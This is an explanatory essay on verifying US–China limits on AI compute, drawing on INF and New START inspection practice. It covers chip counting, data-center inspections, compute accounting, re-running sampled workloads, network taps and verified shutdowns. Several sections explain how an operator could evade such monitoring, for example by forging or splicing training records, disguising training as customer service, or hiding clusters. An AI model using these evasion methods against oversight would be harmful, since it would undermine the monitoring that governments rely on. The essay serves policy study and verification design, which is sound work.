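Chip production resembles Votkinsk more closely. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory those chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives continuous monitoring of chip factories its highest rating and estimates that it could start within a year.

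A chip factory prints many chips on each silicon wafer, and some of the chips don't work. Suppose a plant ships 1,000 wafers with 60 large chips on each. If it declares that 60% work when the true figure is 70%, it has 6,000 undeclared working chips that inspectors would miss if they counted only wafers.

Packaging plants would therefore be a better place to count. There, workers cut up the wafers, test the chips and join the good ones to their memory. AI chips are hard to recognize from the outside early in production, but finished ones are easier to identify because of their large amount of fast memory. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number as it left the plant, as START monitors did with missiles, and any duplicate would show up in their own records. They would also have to watch the destruction of rejected chips, or the operator could label working chips as rejects and keep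 them. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the whole chain, from memory and chip factories to packaging and assembly, and halting production wherever monitoring isn't possible.

Washington and Beijing could not arrange all of this between themselves, because TSMC's main plants are in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Beijing would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for chips. China's own chip plants would need monitors too.

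Production monitoring also misses chips that have already been made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in 2024, and the stock has grown since. The INF Treaty had the same problem with missiles that left the factory before the monitors arrived, but it covered fewer than 3,000 missiles in all.

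### Which rules a perimeter can check

Perimeter access would work well for verifying a limit on equipment. If the agreement capped a site's peak computing speed, inspectors who had counted the chips once and then controlled the gates could be fairly confident that the site stayed under the cap. Perimeter access would work even better for a halt that required operators to switch off their chips. A cluster that normally draws 200 megawatts cannot train a large model on the power needed for lights and security cameras, and inspectors could detect a restart from the power meter and the cooling water.

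A cap on individual training runs would be harder to verify from outside the data center. Scher and colleagues expect external measurements of power, heat and bandwidth to give only "some clues" about what the chips are doing, and would add inspectors, cameras and other checks inside. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious work, in part by installing special hardware in data centers.

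The illustrative cluster uses about 278 gigawatt-hours over 58 days at full power. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it could have used that energy for one illegal training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, several smaller legal runs, or answering customers' questions. In each case, all the chips would still be there and the meter could show the same reading.

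## Limiting what inspectors learn

Inspectors would probably have to enter the computer halls to tell an illegal training run from a legal one, and there they could see far more than they need. Missile inspections posed the same problem, since anyone beside an open silo might learn how the other side built its weapons. Washington and Moscow made this risk tolerable by deciding which fact an inspection had to establish and hiding almost everything else.

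### Warheads under covers

New START inspectors needed to know only how many warheads a missile carried, so the crew could hide the warheads' exact shape under covers.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes three kinds of cover. A hard cover had a fixed shape, and inspectors could measure it before the crew put it on. A soft cover was flexible except for a cap over the warhead's tip, and inspectors could look at it but not measure it. A combined cover had hard parts under a soft skin, and inspectors could measure its height and base diameter. No cover could prevent them from counting the warheads accurately.

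The crew could fit the covers out of the inspectors' sight. To make sure that nobody removed a warhead, inspectors could check the room before and after, and watch or seal its exits. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the covered warheads from a spot no more than five meters away, which the escorts chose.

### Counting neutrons

Under INF, inspectors used radiation to tell one missile from another. American negotiators worried that a canister, whether in the field or leaving Votkinsk, might hold a banned SS-20, which had three warheads, instead of an SS-25, which had one. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Soviet Union agreed after considerable discussion to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming from the canister. *Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes that no other INF verification measure dealt with the missiles' nuclear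 parts.

A neutron count reveals much less than a gamma-ray spectrum, which can show what materials a warhead contains. Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the INF detector in the late 1980s, reports that START and New START inspectors later used it for a different purpose. Under New START, the inspected party could use it to prove that an object mounted beside the warheads, such as a decoy, was not nuclear:

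1. At least 50 meters from the missile, the two sides measured background radiation until a pair of readings averaged 450 counts or fewer. They calculated a comparison number from that average.
2. They placed the detector between seven centimeters and two meters from the object and took two readings.
3. If the average was no higher than the comparison number, they recorded the object as non-nuclear.

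The inspected party could put shields between the detector and any nearby warheads, as long as the shields did not block the object being inspected. Inspectors could therefore learn that a decoy was harmless without measuring the real warheads.

More recent work has kept to the same principle. In March 2023, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research organized a mock inspection at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland. According to *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023), the instruments gave as little output as possible, showed no spectra and stored no data.

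### Equipment, escorts and closed buildings

An instrument might secretly record more than it displays, so New START listed what inspectors could bring, including measuring tools, flashlights and seals. Escorts examined the equipment at the airport and could impound anything they thought had a use unrelated to the inspection. Before a state could bring in its own radiation detectors, it had to hand over a sample set, which the other side had 30 days to accept or reject. The other side could also partly dismantle the detectors that arrived later.

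The inspecting party worried, in turn, that its hosts would tamper with the equipment, so the two sides stored the detectors in tamper-proof containers. Before each use, they checked the containers and tested the detectors.

Inspectors could not use personal electronics at a site, and only the inspected party could take photographs. The inspected party also supplied the satellite navigation receiver that inspectors used to confirm they were at the right silo. To guard against a rigged receiver, the two sides tested it at the airport against points with known coordinates, then sealed it until they reached the silo.

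Inspectors could look only inside spaces large enough to hold a banned item, which protected smaller spaces. INF also barred them from searching a room further if a look from the doorway showed that it held no missile. At closed-out sites, escorts could prove that a covered object was not a missile by weighing it, measuring it or lifting part of the cover.

Escorts stayed with the inspectors and largely controlled where they went. Inspectors could inspect only the area marked on a site diagram. Under New START, a state needed the other side's agreement to shrink that area, unless it was removing a building it had demolished.

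None of these measures could stop inspectors from remembering what they saw. The INF Treaty barred inspectors from disclosing information without their own government's permission. This kept Soviet secrets from being published in the American press, but American inspectors could still report them to US intelligence agencies.

### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom make arms control deals because the access that proves compliance can also expose their weaknesses. Both sides should prefer a deal that preserves the same balance of power at a lower cost than an arms race. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they seldom make one, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

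They set this out in a model in which one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. If we ignore the discount that the model applies to future gains, the condition is:

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states gain from a deal. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is the cheater's expected gain.

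Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If the secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the deal needs a detection rate of at least 44%. At 15%, the required rate rises to 76%. A weapon that a cheater can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

The inspecting state may also learn from closer monitoring how to win a war or an arms race. With enough access, it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If detection rates above 60% require access that is too dangerous, the two states can agree in the first example but not in the second.

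Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods:

- **Between the world wars.** The great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies could easily see ships that took years to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.
- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.
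- **The Cold War.** Most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself, often with satellites.

The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban are another example. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They disagreed because inspectors could tell an underground test from an earthquake but could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

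The Iraqi case is particularly persuasive because captured recordings show officials discussing how inspections might endanger the regime. It is harder to judge how often the trade-off decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but other disputes also contributed to those races.

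### How INF and New START avoided the problem

INF nearly failed for the same reason. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time. American officials later realized they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Some in Washington called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it could have let Soviet inspectors into even a Kellogg's cereal plant.

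In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators settled for less access, limiting inspections to listed sites. They also found a way to image a missile leaving the factory without revealing its technical details. The Soviet leadership came to believe that the military opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would not affect the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty to a change in how both sides judged the risk.

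By 2010, years of inspections under START I had shown both militaries what a visiting team could see, and New START benefited from that experience. The treaty kept inspectors out of missile factories and limited the number of warheads, which inspectors could easily count under covers. If it had limited the explosive power of each warhead instead, inspectors would have needed the information the covers were meant to hide.

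### What a visitor to a training cluster could learn

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse where a site holds secrets besides the item under inspection. A large data center holds many, and some belong to private companies. The table sorts these secrets by whether inspectors need to know them, could do without them, or would learn them however careful the operator was.

| What a visitor could learn | Needed, avoidable or unavoidable | Reason |
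|---|---|---|
| Number, model and serial numbers of chips | Needed | Inspectors check them against the declaration |
| Chip supplier | Unavoidable | The chip model reveals it |
| Chip layout | Rows of racks unavoidable; inside of trays mostly avoidable | Inspectors walk the halls but open few trays |
| Cooling | Capacity unavoidable; design avoidable | Satellites can see the cooling plant, but not the pipes in the racks |
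| Network design | Link speeds needed; the rest avoidable | Speeds show which chips can train together |
| Failure rate | Unavoidable | The site reports every replacement |
| Training schedule | Needed in outline | The operator declares large runs |
| Model size | Avoidable | A cap concerns the total computation |
| Customers' names | Mostly avoidable | Code numbers can usually replace them |
| Weights | Avoidable | Inspectors do not need a copy |

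An inspector who knows only the total compute used in a training run cannot tell how large the model is. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. By that rule, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP could train a model with one trillion weights on 83 trillion tokens, or one with two trillion weights on 42 trillion.

Revealing who supplied the chips is a bigger problem, especially for China. If inspectors found American chips that export rules had barred from China, Washington would know that someone had smuggled them, and the serial numbers might help it find the seller. Beijing could leave those chips off its list for that reason alone. An agreement might need to forbid using inspection data to enforce export controls, although compliance would be hard to verify.

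Failure records are sensitive too. The daily list of replacements would let American engineers calculate how reliable a new Chinese chip was.

### Covers and instruments for a data center

An operator could hide the cables and pipes by fitting a panel over each rack, with openings for the labels on the trays. But a label does not prove what is inside a tray, whereas inspectors can count warheads by the shapes of their covers. Inspectors would still have to choose a few trays for the operator to pull out, perhaps with a mask that showed only the chips and their serial numbers. They could examine the mask beforehand, as they can with warhead covers.

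The operator could also take the photographs. If inspectors questioned a tray, an employee would photograph the disputed part and give each side a print. Paper is safer than a memory card, which might be used to take out other files. The operator could own the fixed cameras, and the inspectors could put their seals on them. The cameras' resolution could be high enough to show someone removing a tray but too low to show what was on a screen.

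Inspectors would have no network access. They would leave their phones and computers outside and use a serial-number reader with no radio and no way to connect to the site's machines. These rules would protect the model weights from theft and the operator from sabotage.

The two sides could build the sealed power meter together and agree how much it reported. A meter that reported every second would give 86,400 readings a day, which might reveal the rhythm of training steps if each took about six seconds. A single daily total would keep that rhythm secret and still show whether the illustrative cluster had used the 4.8 gigawatt-hours that a day at full power requires. But it would also remove much of the detail that helps the inspectors' software distinguish training from other work.

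Each side would also need to trust the meter. One side could build ten identical meters, install one at random, and let the other side dismantle the remaining nine. If the builder had altered one meter, there would be a 90% chance that the other side received it for examination. If the builder had altered two or more, at least one would always be among the nine. This works only if an examiner can recognize an alteration, which is a good reason to keep the electronics simple.

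Because a chip fits almost anywhere, the parties could replace the size rule for containers with a power rule that exempts rooms with too little electricity for a banned training run. Breaking a cap of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days would take 2,000 chips, which need four megawatts at two kilowatts each. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the power needed would be 400 kilowatts. The exemption would protect offices and small computer rooms, including some military ones, but inspectors would still have to check that exempt rooms were not linked together. It would not suit an agreement that counted every chip, because someone could store unpowered chips in an exempt room.

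Another option is for a joint body to receive the data and tell each government only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman say that this would in principle remove the trade-off, but only if both states believed that the body was impartial and free of spies. Iraq's experience would give Beijing grounds to doubt this.

### When the evidence is also the secret

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that evidence and secrets are hard to separate in AI. He borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Volpe, whose *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. A missile silo is easy to recognize and stands apart from civilian industry, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A training cluster is as visible as a silo, but it can do many kinds of work, as a fermenter can, and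 some of that work is secret.

To check a single run, a monitor might ask how the operator links its chips, how heavily it uses them and what data passes between them. According to Daley, the answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments. The other side could store those reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

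Daley also warns of a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying releases less data, which makes the other side less certain and leads it to demand more access. He proposes what he calls filterability, in which the parties would specify what each monitoring channel could reveal, test how much leaked after repeated use, limit how long anyone kept the data and let the inspected party audit all of this. He cites recent work that reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state. Cryptographic proofs could confirm a claim about a run while limiting what else they disclosed, but governments would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

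Daley's objection is strongest against a cap on individual training runs, because inspectors would have to look for breaches in the work that operators most want to hide. It is much weaker against a limit on equipment, because inspectors need only count chips and can ignore what they compute. INF also gives some reason for optimism, since its negotiators took only a few years to replace an unacceptable inspection plan with one both sides could accept. But a state with a large lead in AI would have more to lose from any leak, and Daley doubts that it would have an incentive to accept monitoring at all.

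## Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors could check compliance with INF and New START largely by counting, because the treaties limited physical objects. INF covered missiles and launchers, and New START also covered bombers and warheads. A cap on training runs would limit the work that chips do, but a count of chips shows only how much work they could have done. Inspectors would also need records of the work and some way to test whether the records were accurate.

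### A cluster's accounts for 90 days

The usual proposal is compute accounting. Inspectors calculate how much computing time a site had, subtract the work they can confirm, and check whether the remainder is big enough to have allowed a violation. Baker and colleagues describe a version that counts in chip-hours (one chip available for one hour).

Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP. The operator of the illustrative cluster declares 20 training runs, each just under the cap, and says customers used the chips for most of the remaining time.

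1. In 90 days, 100,000 chips have 216 million chip-hours.
2. At 40% utilization, a chip performs 3.6×10^18 FLOP an hour. The 20 runs add up to 2×10^26 FLOP, so they account for 55.6 million chip-hours.
3. Serving customers accounts for 156 million chip-hours, as much as the whole cluster provides in 65 days.
4. That leaves 4.4 million chip-hours.

In those 4.4 million chip-hours, a cluster could have trained a model with 1.6×10^25 FLOP, well over the cap. The operator would have to show, perhaps with power meter readings, that the chips were idle or under repair.

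The calculation also depends on the declared utilization, because chips that ran faster than declared had time left for other work. The table assumes that the operator declares 40% utilization for training and 20% for serving customers.

| True utilization | Chip-hours freed | Hidden run they allow |
|---|---|---|
| 5% higher (42% and 21%) | 10.1 million | 3.8×10^25 FLOP |
| 10% higher (44% and 22%) | 19.2 million | 7.6×10^25 FLOP |

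An error of 5% in estimating utilization would hide a run almost four times the size of the cap. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to know utilization to within about 1.3%, or to within 0.13% under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. That precision seems out of reach. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Even within the training of Llama 3, Meta saw speeds vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

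A cap of 10^27 FLOP would leave inspectors much more room for error. To break the cap in 90 days, a state would need 27 clusters of this size, each hiding 5% of its work and all training the same model.

To be safe, inspectors could assume that the chips ran at the highest achievable efficiency, but an honest operator might then fail the test. If inspectors assumed 50% efficiency for training when the true figure was 40%, 11 million chip-hours of honest work would look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, possibly in return for payment, but Washington seems unlikely to send engineers to speed up Chinese data centers.

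Power sensors on the chips could reduce the error. But Baker and colleagues warn that power use has no simple relationship to the number of operations, because it also depends on the number format, the temperature and how often the chips fetch data from memory.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Compute accounting fails if the declared work is invented. An operator could run a job once and declare it twice, or submit a program padded with useless calculations that its chips never performed. Either trick would let it account for chip-hours it had spent on something else.

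Most proposals would therefore have inspectors re-run a random sample. For a training run, this could work as follows:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves the state of the model, called a checkpoint, and gives the inspecting party a hash of each one. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The operator has now committed to its record without revealing it.
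2. Inspectors later pick pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random.
3. The operator loads those checkpoints, and the training data it used between them, onto computers that both sides trust. The computers check the files against the hashes.
4. The computers repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint and compare the result with the later one.

If the operator saves 1,000 checkpoints in each of its 20 runs, inspectors have about 20,000 segments to choose from. Rerunning a segment takes 10^22 FLOP, or 2.8 hours on a trusted cluster of 1,000 illustrative chips. If one of the 20 runs never happened, 5% of the segments are false, and 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Those checks would take about a week on the trusted cluster, which has 1% as many chips as the site. Storage is a bigger burden, since 20,000 checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights take up at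 least 40 petabytes.

A segment that passes shows that the declared training leads to the declared result, but not that the operator made its model that way. An operator could join the first half of one run to the second half of another and declare them a single run. Every segment would pass except the one at the join, and 59 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of including it.

Baker and colleagues would therefore run tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. They also want the starting weights and the order of the training data to be verifiably random, so that an operator can't arrange the data in advance to produce a chosen result. They call these defenses powerful but say researchers have done only limited experiments on them.

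Much of this goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed that AI chips log values during training so that inspectors could compare the logs with their own re-runs of parts of the training. Later designs rely less on the chips themselves. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware for protecting confidential computations. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have little reason to trust logs from the other country's chips. External devices avoid some of these problems because the parties can add them to existing clusters and design them for security.

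### MIRI's design for rivals

Re-running requires computers that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build such electronics for warhead inspections and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. To avoid this problem, Cankaya proposes in the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that each side bring its own computers and that no result leave the site until the computers agree.

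1. The operator divides its chips into units, each with one monitored link to the outside. For serving customers, a unit could be a few hundred chips.
2. A network tap on the link copies all the traffic and sends only hashes of it to the inspecting party. The operator receives the same signal, so it can check that the tap sends nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic, with a list of what each part was, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
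4. At any later time, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated room at the site. The room holds three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party.
6. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and looks for violations.
7. If the three agree, a very short result goes to both governments. If they disagree, no result leaves the room and the parties investigate.

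The fast chips that repeat the computation might themselves be compromised. Each side would therefore control them with a much simpler device, which gives them the inputs but withholds the operator's declared answer so that a rigged chip can't copy it.

Cankaya calculates that finding no false records in 3,000 checks would give 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. If false records accounted for the same share of the illustrative cluster's computing, they could hide less than 8×10^23 FLOP in 90 days. That would be precise enough to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and about 50 times more precise than accounting with a 5% error. The calculation assumes that checking a false record always exposes it.

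The tap would miss work that sends nothing out of the unit, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips' time and memory. Small units would limit how much computation could be hidden this way. At 40% utilization, 300 of the illustrative chips would take over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, though only 39 days to reach 10^24.

An operator might also send a model out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years.

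The design works better for serving models than for training them. A large training run links many units, so the inspecting party would need either one perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the fast links inside it. According to Baker and colleagues, the data from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the tap could keep only a sample. They also say that nobody has worked out how to tell from this data whether a cluster ran only the declared program.

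### What exists today

Parts of MIRI's design already exist. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for AI clusters in which processors from rival parties check each other's hashes. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but it runs on a reprogrammable switch. Cankaya wants a version whose circuits can't be reprogrammed, but knows of none.

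Nobody appears to have assembled or attacked the full system. Cankaya's design goal is a system that the parties could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. That timing is far more ambitious than the five years of work that Harack and colleagues assume.

Cankaya's backup plan is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. It would remove the need for the isolated room. One existing program takes 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. By Cankaya's estimate, 100 chips could still produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If no proof failed, that would rule out violations in more than 0.028% of the requests handled by 200,000 chips serving a model of that size. A model 100 times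 larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance. These proofs also use whole numbers, but most AI chips calculate with rounded fractions, and nobody has reproduced that rounding inside a proof.

Baker and colleagues place network taps among several layers of verification that could back each other up.

| Layer | What it could catch | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
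| Security features in AI chips | Jobs that differ from the chip's signed record | Forgeries by anyone who breaks the chip's security | Basic versions on sale; not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work does not explain | Work that stays inside a unit | Taps on sale; analysis unsolved |
| Power sensors and re-running | Large gaps between declared and actual work | Runs smaller than the margin of error | Limited experiments |
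| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | False records that employees recognize | A small, loyal team | Could start soonest; effectiveness unclear |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about one version of external monitoring, in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip would compare the chip's memory with the declared job. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test the processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

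Employees could expose a false record without any new technology. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people as contributors to GPT-4, and some of the people on a project that size would probably notice if a declaration left out a month of training. Inspectors could show staff the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, in a building that the inspecting party secures. Baker and colleagues expect this method to become less effective if AI takes over more of the engineering.

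Combining layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each caught a violation half the time would together catch it 87.5% of the time. But Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined state could probably get around both the chip features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress.

### Telling training from serving customers

Training and serving both pass text through a model, but only training then changes the weights. Software that monitors power and chip activity can often tell the two apart when nobody is trying to deceive it, but inspectors have to assume deception. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this problem using the electric current that chips draw. It cites recordings of Nvidia H200s with periods of training hidden in declared serving.

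Re-running the declared work gives stronger evidence. If the declared answers to customers account for nearly all of a unit's time and traffic, little of either is left for secret training.

Inspectors could also check what is in the chips' memory. The weights of a model that serves customers stay the same from one answer to the next. A device could request random pieces of the declared weights from a server and time the reply, since data takes longer to arrive from another machine. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

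The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors re-run declared work. It would also allow the cruder approach of limiting the chips' speed, their memory bandwidth or the links between them, so that the chips could be used to serve customers but not to train large models. These limits would slow honest operators too, but inspectors would no longer have to interpret every job.

### Reinforcement learning

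During reinforcement learning, a model writes attempts at tasks that look like answers to customers, and writing them can take up most of a run's computation. Suppose a run takes 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the cap of 10^25, with 80% spent on writing attempts and 20% on updating the weights. If the operator passed off the writing as customer service, inspectors would see only 4×10^24 FLOP of training, less than half the cap. The agreement would have to count the writing as part of the run.

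The taps would provide one clue, because the chips that write the attempts regularly need the latest weights. A two-terabyte file arriving over the link every few hours would be hard to explain if the unit were only serving customers. An operator could avoid these transfers by writing all the attempts with one version of the model, though the training would probably work less well.

Re-running a computation would confirm which model produced a piece of text, but not why someone wanted it. A front company could pose as a customer, collect millions of the model's outputs and send them to another site for training. To detect this, inspectors would have to judge the content of the requests, which is more intrusive and more open to error than checking arithmetic.

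Reinforcement learning also weakens one defense against forged training records, in which inspectors set a random order for the training data in advance. They can't do this if the model generates the data as it learns. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the operator did not generate the data in a way that would help it forge a record, but no reliable test for this exists yet.

### When honest results do not match

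Two chips can do the same sum and get different answers. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it rounds the result to 101. AI chips add billions of numbers, and different chips and programs add them in different orders. When a model writes text, a tiny difference can change one word and then all the text after it.

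An honest operator could therefore fail a check. If inspectors tolerated small differences, a cheater could use that tolerance to hide information in its outputs.

Baker and colleagues believe that operators serving a model can remove every source of variation the researchers identified. Operators could record the random numbers their programs use, keep requests that they processed together in the same group, and calculate with whole numbers. Cankaya would let operators keep their usual arithmetic but have them log the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips, and how many requests they handled at once. Cankaya has written a program that uses this information to reproduce the rounding exactly on different hardware, and has demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a fairly small Chinese model.

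This is especially useful for the United States and China, because each would want to re-run the other's work on its own chips. Speed may be a problem. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an entire AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip. Cankaya's program imitates only the arithmetic, so it may be much more efficient, but Cankaya has not yet optimized it.

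Some mismatches would remain. Cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips a bit could each cause one, so Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks.

### Switching the chips off

If the operator still could not confirm its work, the inspecting party could demand that it switch the chips off. Baker and colleagues list a temporary pause among the later steps in a dispute. Switching the chips off is the closest counterpart to the INF Treaty's elimination of missiles, because inspectors would no longer have to work out what the chips were computing.

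A verified shutdown might go like this:

1. The operator stops its programs and overwrites the chips' memory with random data. Inspectors ask for random pieces of that data to confirm that nothing else fits in the memory. Cankaya estimates tens of minutes for a unit's working memory and hours for its drives.
2. Technicians disconnect the racks from the power supply, and inspectors seal the switches and the racks.
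3. Inspectors check the serial numbers against the site's list.
4. Cameras and the power meter keep watch until the parties settle the dispute.

The operator might not have to switch off every chip. Over a 90-day dispute, about 1,280 of the illustrative chips could run at 40% utilization without reaching a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the number falls to 128. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, all 100,000 could stay on, because together they could not reach it.

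Switching off the entire cluster for 90 days would cost $432 million at $2 per chip-hour. An honest operator with a software fault could reasonably resent that. The inspecting party might also abuse the rule by making its own computers report a false mismatch. Cankaya would set a limit on faults and treat a side as suspect if its device caused more than that.

Under INF, a missile was gone for good once inspectors had watched its destruction. A chip that has been off for months can start training again within hours, so inspectors would have to keep watching it. Crushing the chips would be permanent, but it would destroy $3 billion worth of equipment at $30,000 per chip, roughly the price of an H100. Neither shutting down the chips nor crushing them would undo a finished training run. The illustrative cluster can perform 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours, so a shutdown would almost always come too late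 to stop a first violation, though it could prevent a second.

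## Undeclared data centers

Meters, seals and re-run computations work only if the inspecting party knows where the chips are. INF and New START inspectors could visit only sites that the other side had declared, so the United States and Russia relied on national technical means to find hidden missiles.

### Satellites and open displays

Besides satellites, national technical means include radars and equipment for intercepting signals. The Congressional Research Service notes that both states would have used these even without a treaty, because they wanted the intelligence. START I and New START kept INF's bans on interfering with the other side's sensors and hiding weapons from them, in almost identical words. Both treaties still allowed weather shelters and the usual camouflage at missile bases.

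Washington and Beijing would have plenty of precedent for such promises. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*) counted ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties.

Because satellites cannot see through roofs, the treaties also required open displays. Under the INF Treaty, each side had to show its permitted mobile missiles, which made it harder to keep banned ones at the same bases. Under START I, each side could request seven displays a year. Within 12 hours of a request, the other side had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at the chosen bases and leave the launchers in view until 18 hours after the request. One request could cover up to a tenth of the other side's road-mobile launchers, or the bombers at one air base. The Federation of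 American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes extending this to missile silos, with countries opening the silo doors as satellites passed.

A display is less useful for data centers, since a photograph of racks does not show what the chips are computing. A ban on concealment would help more, and could forbid the parties to put large clusters underground, disguise their cooling plants or build unreported power stations for them. A satellite photograph of such concealment would then be evidence of a violation, even if nobody had seen the chips.

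### START I's suspect sites

START I also allowed "suspect-site" inspections, but only at three named facilities in each country: Ogden, Sacramento and Magna in the United States, and Zlatoust, Bershet and Petropavlovsk in the Soviet Union. Inspectors went there to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles. The START I inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, set the same notice periods as INF's short-notice inspections. These visits counted toward the annual quota of 15 for checking declared data. New START dropped the list, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

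An AI agreement could include a similar list of sites that could hold a training cluster but whose owners say they do not. Cryptocurrency mines are obvious candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average site has 75 megawatts, enough for about 75,000 H100s. But the list would not include any building that the other side had never noticed.

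### Why hidden missiles were less of a worry

A hidden missile needs a launcher, a trained crew and regular maintenance to be of much military use. A new type also needs flight tests, which radar can track. The Soviet Union could have kept missiles at a secret base, but the Congressional Research Service reports that analysts thought this would be costly and risky.

Hiding missiles was still possible. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate INF, told the Senate in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence that the United States would notice a militarily meaningful force. By 2010, any missiles Moscow had hidden before START I would have been aging and probably poorly maintained. Linton Brooks, a START I negotiator quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said the feared stock of spare missiles had proved "not to be a genuine worry".

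A hidden training cluster needs electricity, cooling and a small staff. Its tests take place indoors. Its operators can transfer the finished model as a file and run it at a declared data center that serves customers, so the chips used for training can stay hidden.

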